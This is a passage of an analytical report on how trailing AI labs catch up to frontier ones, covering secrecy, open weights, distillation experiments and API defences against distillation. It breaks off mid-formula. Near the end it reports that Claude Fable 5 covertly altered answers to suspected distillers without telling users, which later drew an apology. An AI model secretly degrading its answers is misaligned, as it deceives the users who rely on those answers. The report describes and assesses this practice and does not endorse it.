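|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | Gopher, DeepMind | Yes | No | Restricted API | 7 |
| GPT-3 | OPT-175B, Meta | Yes | No | Restricted API at first | 23 |
| GPT-3 | GLM-130B, Tsinghua and Zhipu | Yes | No | Restricted API at first | 26 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Llama 3.1 405B, Meta | No | No | Yes | 16 |
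| Llama 2 (July 2023) | Yi-34B, 01.AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| o1 (September 2024) | R1, DeepSeek | No | No | Answers and summaries of reasoning | 4 |

In these cases, copying wasn't reliably faster when the leader was more open. R1 took about as long as Yi-34B, although 01.AI could build on an open model and OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how o1 worked. But the tasks weren't equally hard, so this doesn't show that secrecy makes no difference. Matching GPT-3 or GPT-4 required an enormous pre-training run, while DeepSeek matched o1 mostly by applying a new training method to a model it already had. It later put the cost of that extra training at about $294,000. If OpenAI had published everything, DeepSeek might have matched o1 in two months, though this can't be tested.

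The sample is also biased towards success. A lab that fails to match a leader rarely publishes the result, and one that succeeds usually chooses the tests it is judged by. Cottier warns that even the GPT-3 study generalises from a few cases in one narrow area, and that its estimates often span a factor of ten. The most informative comparison is between DeepMind and Meta, because the leader was equally open to both. It suggests that a follower's resources and interest can matter more than anything in the leader's paper.

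### Knowing that something works

A rough calculation shows why a demonstration can be valuable even without an explanation. Suppose a project costs $C$, is worth $B$ if it succeeds, and has a probability $p$ of succeeding. A lab that cares only about the expected return should go ahead if

$$pB > C.$$

Suppose a project costs $50 million and would be worth $200 million if it worked. If a lab thinks the chance of that is 10%, the expected value is $20 million and the lab should decline. Once a rival shows that it works, the chance might rise to 80% and the expected value to $160 million, which makes the project clearly worth trying at the same cost. A lab with only $5 million still can't afford it.

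Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the most important factor that sped up its followers, ahead of donated computing and open-source tools. A lack of knowledge held back the richest labs, while a lack of money and skill held back the others. Cottier thinks that if OpenAI hadn't published its papers on GPT-3 and on how performance grows with scale, another lab would have made one of the two discoveries about six months later, with a range of one to 18 months. This estimate is speculative, but it gives a plausible upper limit on how much time secrecy could have gained OpenAI against its strongest rivals.

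### The leaders publish less

In 2022, Cottier estimated a 70% chance that OpenAI, Google and DeepMind would become more secretive about language models. In its March 2023 GPT-4 report, OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding details about the model.

Google DeepMind followed with stricter vetting of its papers to protect its competitive edge, seven current and former scientists told the Financial Times, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher couldn't imagine the company releasing the Transformer papers today.

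At the sixfold rate of algorithmic progress in the earlier example, a six-month embargo would add about 3.7 months to the lag of a follower with no other way to learn the method. But the embargo partly formalized an existing practice. Cottier estimates that OpenAI had held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind the Gopher paper for nine.

It is unclear whether the six-month rule still applies in late 2026. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, describes frustration in DeepMind's London office over legally binding limits on what employees may say, though that dispute is more about public speech than technical papers. Google DeepMind still offers the Gemma family of open models, which is separate from its flagship Gemini models.

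In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called a pivot from its earlier strategy. In August it changed course again and released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer. The same day, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay defending both open models and distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). Meta was behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the time, and a company that is behind gains more than it loses from this principle.

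The largest release came on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announces a model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active for each token. The licence limits commercial use but lets many developers use the model for free. Meta had launched a newer model, Muse Spark 1.3, in September, but *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company wouldn't say whether it would release that model's weights. The retreat from open weights was therefore only partial, and Chinese followers can again download a large American model.

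### People and independent discovery

Researchers also take knowledge of methods with them when they change jobs. They can't legally take code, but they remember which experiments failed, and papers seldom report those. Fortune (2026) describes high-profile departures from Google DeepMind and its struggle to keep its top researchers. In 2025, before it built Muse Spark, Meta recruited several people who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models.

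Some researchers have moved from American companies to Chinese ones. Wu Yonghui left Google for ByteDance in early 2025, and Yao Shunyu went from OpenAI to Tencent later that year. Such moves probably help, though nobody outside the companies can measure how many months a single hire saves. They can't account for much of DeepSeek's success. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, found in 2025 that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work.

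The evidence for independent discovery is clearer. Moonshot AI published a paper on its reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, in the same week that R1 came out. Like R1, it used reinforcement learning with fairly simple rewards and no tree search. Alibaba had previewed a reasoning model in November 2024. These labs all knew from o1 that reasoning models work, but they seem to have worked out separately how to build one. This suggests that OpenAI could have kept the method to itself for only a few months.

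### American companies build on Chinese models

Open weights now also flow from China to the United States. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee reported in November that companies across the American economy use Chinese open-weight models. They attribute this to price, ease of customisation and near-frontier performance, and say that the United States has no competitive open alternative at the price customers want. The committees treat this dependence as a security threat and recommend measures against it, so they have some reason to stress how far the models have spread.

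Luong reports that in January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost about $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost about $4.81, although both scored 47 on the same index of ability.

The report's three examples are Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Airbnb's assistant, built on customised Qwen models, handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb runs the models on infrastructure in the United States and has paid no Chinese developer for them. In an April 2026 letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee noted that the company had publicly called Qwen "fast and cheap".

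Anysphere's case is closest to the copying described above, because the company develops models itself. According to the House China Select Committee, Anysphere reportedly built its Composer 2 model on an open-weight model from Moonshot. An American developer thus skipped pre-training by using a Chinese company's work, just as DeepSeek had used Llama for its small models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) concludes from several such launches that the borrowing goes both ways.

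None of this shows that the leading labs depend on Chinese research, because Airbnb and DoorDash are customers, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose which outside methods they use. Luong argues that Chinese labs are now central to developing the methods that drive progress, and cites two that R1 helped to popularise, activating only part of a large network for each token and reasoning step by step. Google researchers had published work on both methods years before R1. DeepSeek's group-scoring method is a better example, since developers elsewhere adopted it widely after R1.

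### China drafts controls of its own

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to their list of controlled exports, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the proposal would ban the export of 14 and restrict the other 26. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. The proposal also covers some advanced methods of designing AI chips.

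China's draft export controls would cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft also exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, so in its present form it would not restrict existing open models. It would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Companies must already register some transfers in advance, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

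Still, a government can refuse a licence even when the procedure is simple. Until now, Chinese developers have mostly decided for themselves whether to release their models' weights. If the final rules require approval for new releases, Beijing could cut off American companies and perhaps slow the exchange of models between Chinese labs and foreign researchers.

### Can open followers replace a closed leader?

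If every leading American lab stopped publishing, Chinese labs, Meta, universities and independent researchers could still learn from one another, as they already do to some extent. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, drew on ideas from outside the closed leading labs. Its architecture is very close to that of DeepSeek's V3, and Moonshot trained it with a version of Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights that the American researcher Keller Jordan and collaborators had made public in 2024. Moonshot worked out how to use Muon at large scale and published the result.

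The weakness of such a group is that its members repeat one another's work and can't easily pool their chips. Say that eight labs each have a tenth of the leader's computing for experiments, and that 40% of their experiments duplicate someone else's. Together they do

$$8 \times 0.1 \times (1-0.4) = 0.48$$

of the leader's useful experiments, or about half. Twice as many labs would close the gap if the rate of duplication stayed the same, though it would probably rise. And some methods show their value only in a single very large run. Eight small labs can't perform that run by sharing papers, so the group might never find out that such a method works.

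Open followers seem to need the leader's demonstrations more than its papers. They worked out how to build a reasoning model within months, without OpenAI's method, but OpenAI had already shown that it was worth doing. If the leader kept its best models for internal use, the followers would have to choose their own research directions and pay for more of the failed experiments themselves.

The group also lasts only while its members want to publish. Openness helps a trailing company attract users and outside developers, but once the company has something its rivals lack, publishing gives that advantage away. Alibaba already keeps its best models closed, and Meta kept Muse Spark closed when it thought it had partly caught up. A follower close to the frontier has the same reasons for secrecy that OpenAI had with GPT-4.

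## Experiments on what training on a stronger model's outputs transfers

A lab that keeps its papers and weights private but sells access to its model still supplies followers with the model's answers. Researchers can test fairly directly how much those answers help by measuring a student model before and after training it on a stronger model's outputs. Nearly all the student models in published experiments are much smaller than a leading Chinese lab's best model, which limits what the results can show about fast followers.

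### Early students copied style

The best-known early test, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online. Crowd workers who didn't know which model wrote each answer rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes worse. In one example, a fine-tuned model explained a machine learning method in the same format as ChatGPT, with a confident opening, a list of differences and a summary, but its explanation was completely wrong, while ChatGPT's was mostly right.

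Gudibande and colleagues found that starting from a larger base model helped, but adding more ChatGPT data didn't. A student trained only on about 6,000 questions and answers about facts of the kind found in Wikipedia came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on such questions. To match ChatGPT across a wide range of tasks, they argued, a weak base model would need an imitation dataset much closer in size to pre-training data.

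### What reasoning traces changed

Some reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and, for a time, Google's Gemini, showed users their full reasoning, so developers could train student models on it as well as on the answers.

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that a good base model needs very few such examples. The researchers collected about 59,000 questions, had a Gemini model answer them with its reasoning visible, and kept 1,000 that were difficult, varied and cleanly formatted. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. Its score on the 2024 AIME, the competition exam also used for R1, rose from 26.7% to 50%. It reached 56.7% when the researchers kept it from finishing too early by adding the word "Wait" to its reasoning. The Gemini teacher scored 60%, a difference of one problem on the 30-problem exam.

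The examples probably brought out ability the student already had. Training on all 59,000 examples helped little more than training on the 1,000, and a grader judged only about 54% of the 1,000 solutions correct. If the student had been learning new mathematics, the wrong solutions should have hurt it and the extra examples should have helped more. So *s1* doesn't really contradict the 2023 result, because Qwen2.5-32B was a far stronger base model than the ones Gudibande and colleagues used, and they had said the base model mattered most.

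Smaller students seem to need more data. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran over 1,000 experiments on how to choose questions and answers, then trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 1.2 million examples written by QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. The student's score rose from 8% to 53% on the 2025 AIME and from 16% to 52% on a programming test. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which depend more on specialist knowledge, its score fell from 12.7% to 10.2%.

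The datasets are much larger than those of 2023, and their examples are much longer. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, Stanford's Alpaca set from that year had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, while the OpenThoughts set has about 10 billion tokens. OpenThoughts has 23 times as many prompts but roughly 1,000 times as much text, because the average example grew from about 190 tokens to over 8,000.

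### How much the trace is worth

In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) separate the value of a stronger model's working from the value of its answers. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on two sets of mathematics problems. GSM8K contains multi-step school arithmetic word problems, and MATH contains harder competition problems. The paper is mainly about defences against distillation, but an appendix compares commercial teacher models without such defences.

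| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |
| Traces from an open 7-billion-parameter model | about 57% | about 15% |

On GSM8K, students trained on traces score 48 to 51 percentage points higher than students trained on answers alone. Students that have learned to write the steps can do the calculations one at a time, while those that see only answers have to produce the result of several at once. The raw model's score of under 1% understates its ability, since Meta's own instruction-trained version of the same model gets about 78%. But the answers-only student had learned what a final answer should look like and still scored only 3.43%,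 so it probably lacked the habit of working through a problem.

On MATH, training on the trace added only 1 to 5 points to the answers-only score. Most of the improvement over the raw model came from training on questions and answers. The trace probably helped so little because the student learned to write steps on these problems too, but got too many of them wrong.

The open teacher, a small model that DeepSeek had made by distillation, worked about as well as the commercial teachers. It scores 87% on GSM8K and 62% on MATH, and the student reached about two thirds of the teacher's score on GSM8K and a quarter on MATH, the harder test. A more capable teacher would probably not have made up the shortfall. For skills at this level, a follower that lost access to American APIs would lose almost nothing, because it could download a teacher that works about as well.

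The commercial traces were also only summaries, according to Allouah and colleagues. Summaries were enough for school arithmetic but may not be for harder skills.

### When a better teacher stops helping

Some of the limit comes from the student's size. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, mostly at Apple, on up to 512 billion tokens. They measured each model's loss, which is lower the more probability the model gives to the words that actually come next. For a model that learns from ordinary text, they write the loss as

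$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the loss that remains for any model because text is partly unpredictable. The other constants come from fitting the formula to many training runs. More data shrinks only the second fraction, so a small model still has the loss from $A/N^{\alpha}$ no matter how much data it is trained on.

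A distilled student's loss depends on its own size, the number of tokens it trains on, and the teacher's loss. The teacher's size matters only through its effect on the teacher's loss. As the teacher gets better, the student improves at first, then levels off, and eventually gets worse. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap. The better the teacher, the further the student's probabilities end up from the teacher's, until the student no longer benefits from the teacher's improvement.

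They also found that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training if a teacher already exists and the student's training budget stays below a threshold, which rises with the student's size. With enough data and compute, ordinary training does at least as well. A follower's teacher already exists, but the follower may train its largest models on enough data to pass the threshold. However, the experiments used the teacher's full probabilities during pre-training, which an API doesn't provide, so the results are at best a rough guide to fine-tuning on purchased text.

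Fine-tuning on text gives a similar result, though perhaps for other reasons. DeepSeek-R1 beats QwQ-32B by 8 points on a test of graduate-level science and by 23 on a set of engineering entrance questions. Yet Guha and colleagues found that students trained on QwQ-32B's outputs scored about 2 to 3 points higher on average across their tests than students trained on DeepSeek-R1's. They also found that removing wrong answers from the training data made no significant difference. A model's own scores are a poor guide to how useful it is as a teacher, so a follower has to try several, and the best one may be freely available.

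### Practising on the student's own mistakes

Ishmam and Marino point out that when a student model copies a teacher, its small errors lead it into unfamiliar situations. This matters more as tasks get longer. If the student has a 1% chance of such an error at each step, its chance of making at least one is about 10% over 10 steps and 63% over 100.

Researchers call the remedy, in which the teacher scores every token of the student's own attempt, on-policy distillation. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, describe the most common version, in which the reward for the student's token $y_t$ is in effect

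$$r_t = \log P_{\mathcal{T}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}) - \log P_{\mathcal{S}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the question and $y_{<t}$ is what the student has written so far. If the student gave its chosen word a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the reward is −1.61 and training makes the word less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the reward is +0.59. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, the student may get a single reward for an answer thousands of tokens long.

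A follower can't calculate $P_{\mathcal{T}}$ through an API that returns only text. It could ask the teacher to grade a whole attempt, but a grade gives much less information about which step went wrong. So in practice, on-policy distillation requires a teacher whose weights the follower has, either its own model or an open one. Followers still use the method. Li and colleagues list Alibaba's Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo and Z.ai's GLM-5 among the models whose developers report large gains from it. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) applies the method at an earlier stage of training, comparing teacher and student on the 16 words to which the student assigns the highest probability.

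Having a teacher model's weights doesn't guarantee that a student will learn from it. Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student with two teachers in turn. The first was a model of the same size that had gone through extra reinforcement learning, and the student closed more than 80% of the gap between itself and that teacher. The second had 7 billion parameters and slightly higher scores, but came from the same training recipe as the student, and the student learned nothing from it. When they used the second teacher to train the first, the first lost everything it had gained from the extra reinforcement learning. A teacher apparently has to offer something new, in a style of reasoning close enough to the student's own.

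A student can acquire the similar style through ordinary imitation. A student first trained to imitate 200,000 of its teacher's answers did better in on-policy distillation than one that started without them, and stayed ahead. This is one way text from an API could help even if later training uses other teachers.

The teacher's scores also become less useful in long answers. Li and colleagues cut off the student's attempts at various points and had the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens of the student's work, the teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points above the student's. After 16,000 tokens, the advantage was 2 points. By then the student's attempt had usually diverged so far from what the teacher would have written that the teacher couldn't correct it. This suggests that the teacher's scores may be less useful for training on tasks that take hours.

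### Agents need somewhere to practise

Imitation also helps with agents, which are models that work on a computer over many turns, running commands and reading the output. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 100,000 recorded agent sessions. Its score rose from 29.1% to 54.0% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and from 7.5% to 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of varied command-line work.

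Recording a session requires a task, a working computer environment to attempt it in, and usually a test of whether the attempt succeeded. Raoof and colleagues compared 95 sources of tasks, generating 10,000 sessions from each. A small student model trained on these sessions scored between 0.4% and 10.9% on Terminal-Bench, depending on the source. A follower with access to a strong teacher therefore gains little from it if the tasks are badly chosen.

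The strongest agent can be the worst teacher. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) turned questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow into tasks with automatic tests, then trained Qwen3 students on 8,100 successful sessions from each of four teachers, with the same tasks for every teacher. The scores are for Terminal-Bench 2.0.

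| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Average turns per session | 8-billion student | 32-billion student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 10.5% | 20.6% |

Claude finished in about half as many turns as DeepSeek, often changing files without first looking at them, whereas DeepSeek kept checking. Yang and colleagues argue that students learn more from seeing a teacher inspect, act and verify. To test this, they hid some of DeepSeek's turns from the student during training. Hiding turns in which DeepSeek looked at something relevant to a later action lowered the larger student's score by 3.4 points, while hiding the same number of turns at random lowered it by 1.5. Even training on 2,500 of DeepSeek's failed sessions produced about as good a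 student as training on 8,100 of Claude's successful ones. Claude can probably skip the checks because it correctly predicts what they would show, but a weaker student that learns to skip them will predict incorrectly.

Recorded sessions also can't show what would have happened if the student had typed something else. To learn that, the student has to practise in a live environment, which is slow. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which describes an openly published training recipe, explains that each reward in coding-agent training requires starting an isolated computer and running a set of tests, after the model has taken tens to hundreds of actions. Training on about 4,000 tasks raised the model's SWE-Bench Verified score only from 65.6% to 67.8%. But a follower doesn't have to build every environment itself. *Tmax* (2026), for example, offers a public set of terminal tasks for reinforcement learning.

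### How much distillation matters at the frontier

Outside researchers can't run these experiments on a leading lab's largest model, so estimates of how much distillation helps such a model come from people who have trained smaller ones. The analyst Ben Thompson has argued that distillation now happens during reinforcement learning and is becoming more important. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks the opposite.

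In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert writes that distillation matters mostly at the start of post-training. A lab collects about a million prompts with good completions and fine-tunes its model on them so that it begins to reason in the right way. This can be very useful when the lab enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics. The lab then has much more work to do, including filtering, new data and extensive reinforcement learning. Lambert doubts that Chinese labs use the strongest American models as graders at this later stage, because it would cost too much and the grades would be noisy.

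Published recipes fit this description. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, lists the stages for Z.ai's GLM-5 as one round of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, first for reasoning, then for agents, then for general use. Lambert expects fine-tuning to account for a smaller share of the final performance as reinforcement learning grows. He gives no measured figure for the uplift. His *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says that the amount of data Anthropic accused two Chinese labs of taking could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but that the benefit would be hard to express as a number of months.

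Beren Millidge, a researcher at the American AI company Zyphra, says that losing access to American models wouldn't hamper Chinese labs much. Distilled data is an easy way to start reinforcement learning, but the large gains come later, when a model is trained on its own attempts at problems with checkable answers. Training on another model's attempts doesn't help at that point. The usual bottlenecks are varied environments and reliable checkers, which a lab has to build itself.

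The value of a cheap start depends on how often the model succeeds before practice begins. If it makes 16 attempts at a problem and succeeds with probability $p$ each time, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^{16}$$

When $p$, the model's chance of solving a problem on one attempt, is 0.1%, its chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1.6%, so it learns nothing from nearly every problem. If some distilled examples raise $p$ to 5%, that chance rises to 56%. Without the examples, the lab would need about 820 attempts per problem to get the same chance. So the follower can replace distillation with computing, as Millidge says, but on problems far beyond its model's ability it might need fifty times as many attempts, which would matter to a lab short of chips. The lab could reduce the number of attempts by starting with easier problems.

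Millidge's main evidence is R1-Zero, which shows that a very large, strong base model can do without worked solutions. But in DeepSeek's R1 paper, a smaller model gained more from a stronger model's outputs than from reinforcement learning alone. Large-scale reinforcement learning brought a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to 47% on the 2024 AIME, while fine-tuning the same model on R1's outputs brought it to 72.6%. However, R1 is DeepSeek's own model, and a follower with one strong model can use it to train all its smaller ones.

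Chinese labs could also hire experts instead of training on American models' outputs. American labs pay experts through companies such as Scale and Surge to solve problems and write down their reasoning, and Millidge sees Chinese labs' use of American models as a cheaper version of this. China has plenty of experts who could do this work, but Millidge doesn't estimate what it would cost or how long it would take to organise.

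Lambert and Millidge work on open models and benefit from being able to train on other models' outputs, just as the companies that accuse Chinese labs benefit from restrictions. The two don't entirely agree. Lambert says in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that stopping Chinese labs from extracting hidden reasoning is important for keeping the American lead, which would make little sense if the reasoning were worthless. He thinks completions without the reasoning would be very hard to train on. The GSM8K results suggest that summaries can be enough for easy skills, so his claim is more plausible for difficult ones.

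### From small students to large ones

The experiments could overstate what a leading follower gains. A 3-billion-parameter model that can barely answer a word problem can learn a lot from almost any competent teacher. A model six months behind the frontier already reasons well, and may be much more capable than the open models that would teach a small student as well as a frontier model would. Published studies also usually stop after the fine-tuning, but a leading follower will then train its model heavily, and that training might have produced the same gains without the fine-tuning.

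These experiments could also understate how much followers depend on frontier teachers. Larger students can learn more from a strong teacher, so the capacity gap between teacher and student should matter less for them. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the 32-billion-parameter student gained more than the 8-billion-parameter one from every teacher. A frontier teacher may also have skills that no open model has, which tests of school arithmetic can't detect. In that case, the follower couldn't get those skills by switching to an open teacher.

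A convincing test would require training a large model twice with the same amount of computing, once on the leader's outputs and once on the best open alternatives. Only a few companies could afford it, and they have little reason to publish the result. It would also be difficult to decide which data belongs in each run, because a leader's model can contribute indirectly. Interconnects gives the example of a lab that uses a GPT model to train a small program for converting documents to text, uses that program to prepare a huge dataset, and trains a new model on it from scratch. Stronger models also helped produce the training data of the open models used as students, so a study that starts from Qwen may be measuring the effect of further distillation on a model that was already partly distilled.

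### Can a student pass its teacher?

A student can in principle outperform its teacher. Some of the students that Busbridge and colleagues trained reached a lower loss than their teachers. In the mathematics and agent experiments above, where students copied written solutions, the students scored below their teachers on the main tests, though in *s1* the gap was only one problem.

The more promising route is to train a model on a stronger model's outputs first and then on its own attempts. In the second stage, a program checks the answers, so the model isn't limited to its teacher's level. Lambert points out in Interconnects that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was at one time ahead of the larger Opus, which he attributes largely to good distillation from Opus inside the company. But Anthropic had full access to the teacher, which a foreign follower doesn't have. By the time a follower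 finishes this training, the leader has probably released something better than the model the follower copied.

Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, thinks this dependence may even benefit the leaders. According to Interconnects, he argues that Chinese labs that rely on distillation will never learn the techniques they need to take the lead, so cutting them off would help the United States in the short term but might make them stronger competitors later. In Interconnected's *why do some chinese ai labs distill*, Xu expects a cutoff to set labs back only temporarily, and to hurt independent labs most because large technology companies have more data of their own. The claim that distillation keeps labs from learning to lead is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's record of inventing training methods that others copied, but it may be true of labs that buy examples instead of building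 their own tasks and checkers.

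## Attempts to restrict API outputs, and how well they work

The leading American labs have spent years trying to keep their models' outputs out of rivals' training data. The table lists their measures roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Measure | Who adopted it, and when | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use that forbid training rival models | OpenAI, by early 2023; Anthropic has similar terms | Every customer |
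| Country block | OpenAI, July 2024 | API users in China and other unsupported countries |
| Ownership rule | Anthropic, September 2025 | Companies whose majority owners are in such countries, wherever they operate |
| Identity check | OpenAI, April 2025 | Organisations that want some of its most advanced models through the API |
| Hidden or summarised reasoning | OpenAI, September 2024; Google and Anthropic, May 2025 | Nearly all users |
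| Check for edited conversations | Anthropic, August 2026 | New API accounts using Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Altered answers, later a visible switch to a weaker model | Anthropic, June 2026 | Requests that it flags as frontier AI development |
| Approved customers only | Anthropic, 2026 | Everyone without approval to use its Mythos models |

### Contracts, countries and identities

OpenAI and Anthropic generally forbid customers to build competing models with their outputs, but Lambert writes in Interconnects that the labs have hardly enforced this rule. Before the recent Chinese cases, Lambert knew of only one prominent instance of a lab restricting a company's accounts. American companies break the rule too. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when OpenAI's lawyer asked him in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models.

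China was never on OpenAI's list of supported countries, but Chinese developers used the API anyway until OpenAI began blocking their connections on 9 July 2024. Microsoft said that its cloud customers in China could still reach OpenAI's models. The block was based on location, so it didn't affect a Chinese company's office in Singapore. Anthropic's ownership rule covers such offices, but it works only if Anthropic knows who its customers are.

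Identity checks make it harder for API users to misrepresent who or where they are. OpenAI asks for a government ID from a supported country, and one ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. Anthropic has strengthened its checks and looks for signs of distillation in its API traffic. But when Anthropic bans accounts, others replace them within hours, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*.

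Distillers are also hard to detect because they are rare. If one account in a thousand belongs to a distiller, a detector that catches 95% of distillers but wrongly flags 1% of honest users would flag 950 distillers and 9,990 honest users among a million accounts. A provider that banned every flagged account would lose about ten honest customers for each distiller it banned.

### Hiding the reasoning

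A provider can give every user less to copy, so that it doesn't have to identify distillers. All three leading labs now summarise their models' reasoning, though summaries were enough to teach small student models school arithmetic. Allouah and colleagues also cite Zhang and colleagues (2026), who trained a separate model to reconstruct detailed reasoning from a model's summaries and answers.

Many labs have also restricted access to the probability of each word, which their APIs once returned, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026). Starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic no longer lets API users write the beginning of the model's reply.

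Anthropic's API returns Claude's reasoning in blocks, which a developer's program sends back with the next message so that the model can continue from them. Anthropic's newest measure, on Fable 5.1, is to check that nothing before a block has changed. For accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, Anthropic says a request with an edited history normally returns an error. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) explains that the check makes it harder to extract reasoning. The check also requires some honest developers to rewrite their software, especially if it shortens old conversations to save money. Developers who switch between models may also lose some reasoning. Opus 5.5, for example, can't read Fable 5.1's blocks and answers without them, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*.

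Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a larger Qwen model's responses to 10,000 questions, and tested nine ways of changing those responses. Only removing the reasoning and leaving the answer hurt the smaller model much. Its score on 500 competition mathematics problems fell from 67.8% to 31.4%. Its programming score didn't fall, probably because a finished program already shows how to solve the problem.

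Jiang concludes that stripping the working from responses would also ruin the service for honest users, since the teacher's own mathematics score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. This drop is strange, because deleting the working from a finished response shouldn't change its answer. The stripping probably removed or garbled many answers too, in which case the experiment exaggerates both the protection and the harm to honest users. Hiding the reasoning of a model like o1 doesn't make it less accurate, but it does prevent users from checking how the model reached an answer.

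### Altering the answers

Jiang's other eight defences, which reworded the teacher's responses, cut them short or replaced some with wrong ones, barely affected the student. Replacing 30% of the responses with deliberate errors lowered the student's mathematics score by about one point and the teacher's from 78% to about 60%. But according to Alibaba, the same student scored 75.5% on the full version of this test before this training. Training on the teacher's responses may therefore not have improved the student's mathematics, which would leave a defence little to prevent.

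When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it limited the model's answers to some requests without telling users. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible* (2026) describes this as degrading or altering answers to suspected distillers, while Anthropic called it a safeguard for "frontier LLM development". Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it. After an outcry it apologised, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), and said that an older model, Opus 4.8, would visibly answer flagged requests instead.

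Researchers have looked for alterations that hurt a student more than a user. In antidistillation sampling (ADS), a 2025 method by Savani and colleagues, the provider keeps a small model as a stand-in for the student. As the teacher writes, ADS estimates which next words would help the stand-in learn, and steers the teacher away from them. Allouah and colleagues propose a cheaper method, Product-of-Experts (PoE), which blends the two models' probabilities:

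$$\pi_{\text{rel}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1-\gamma}\;\pi_{\text{stu}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}$$

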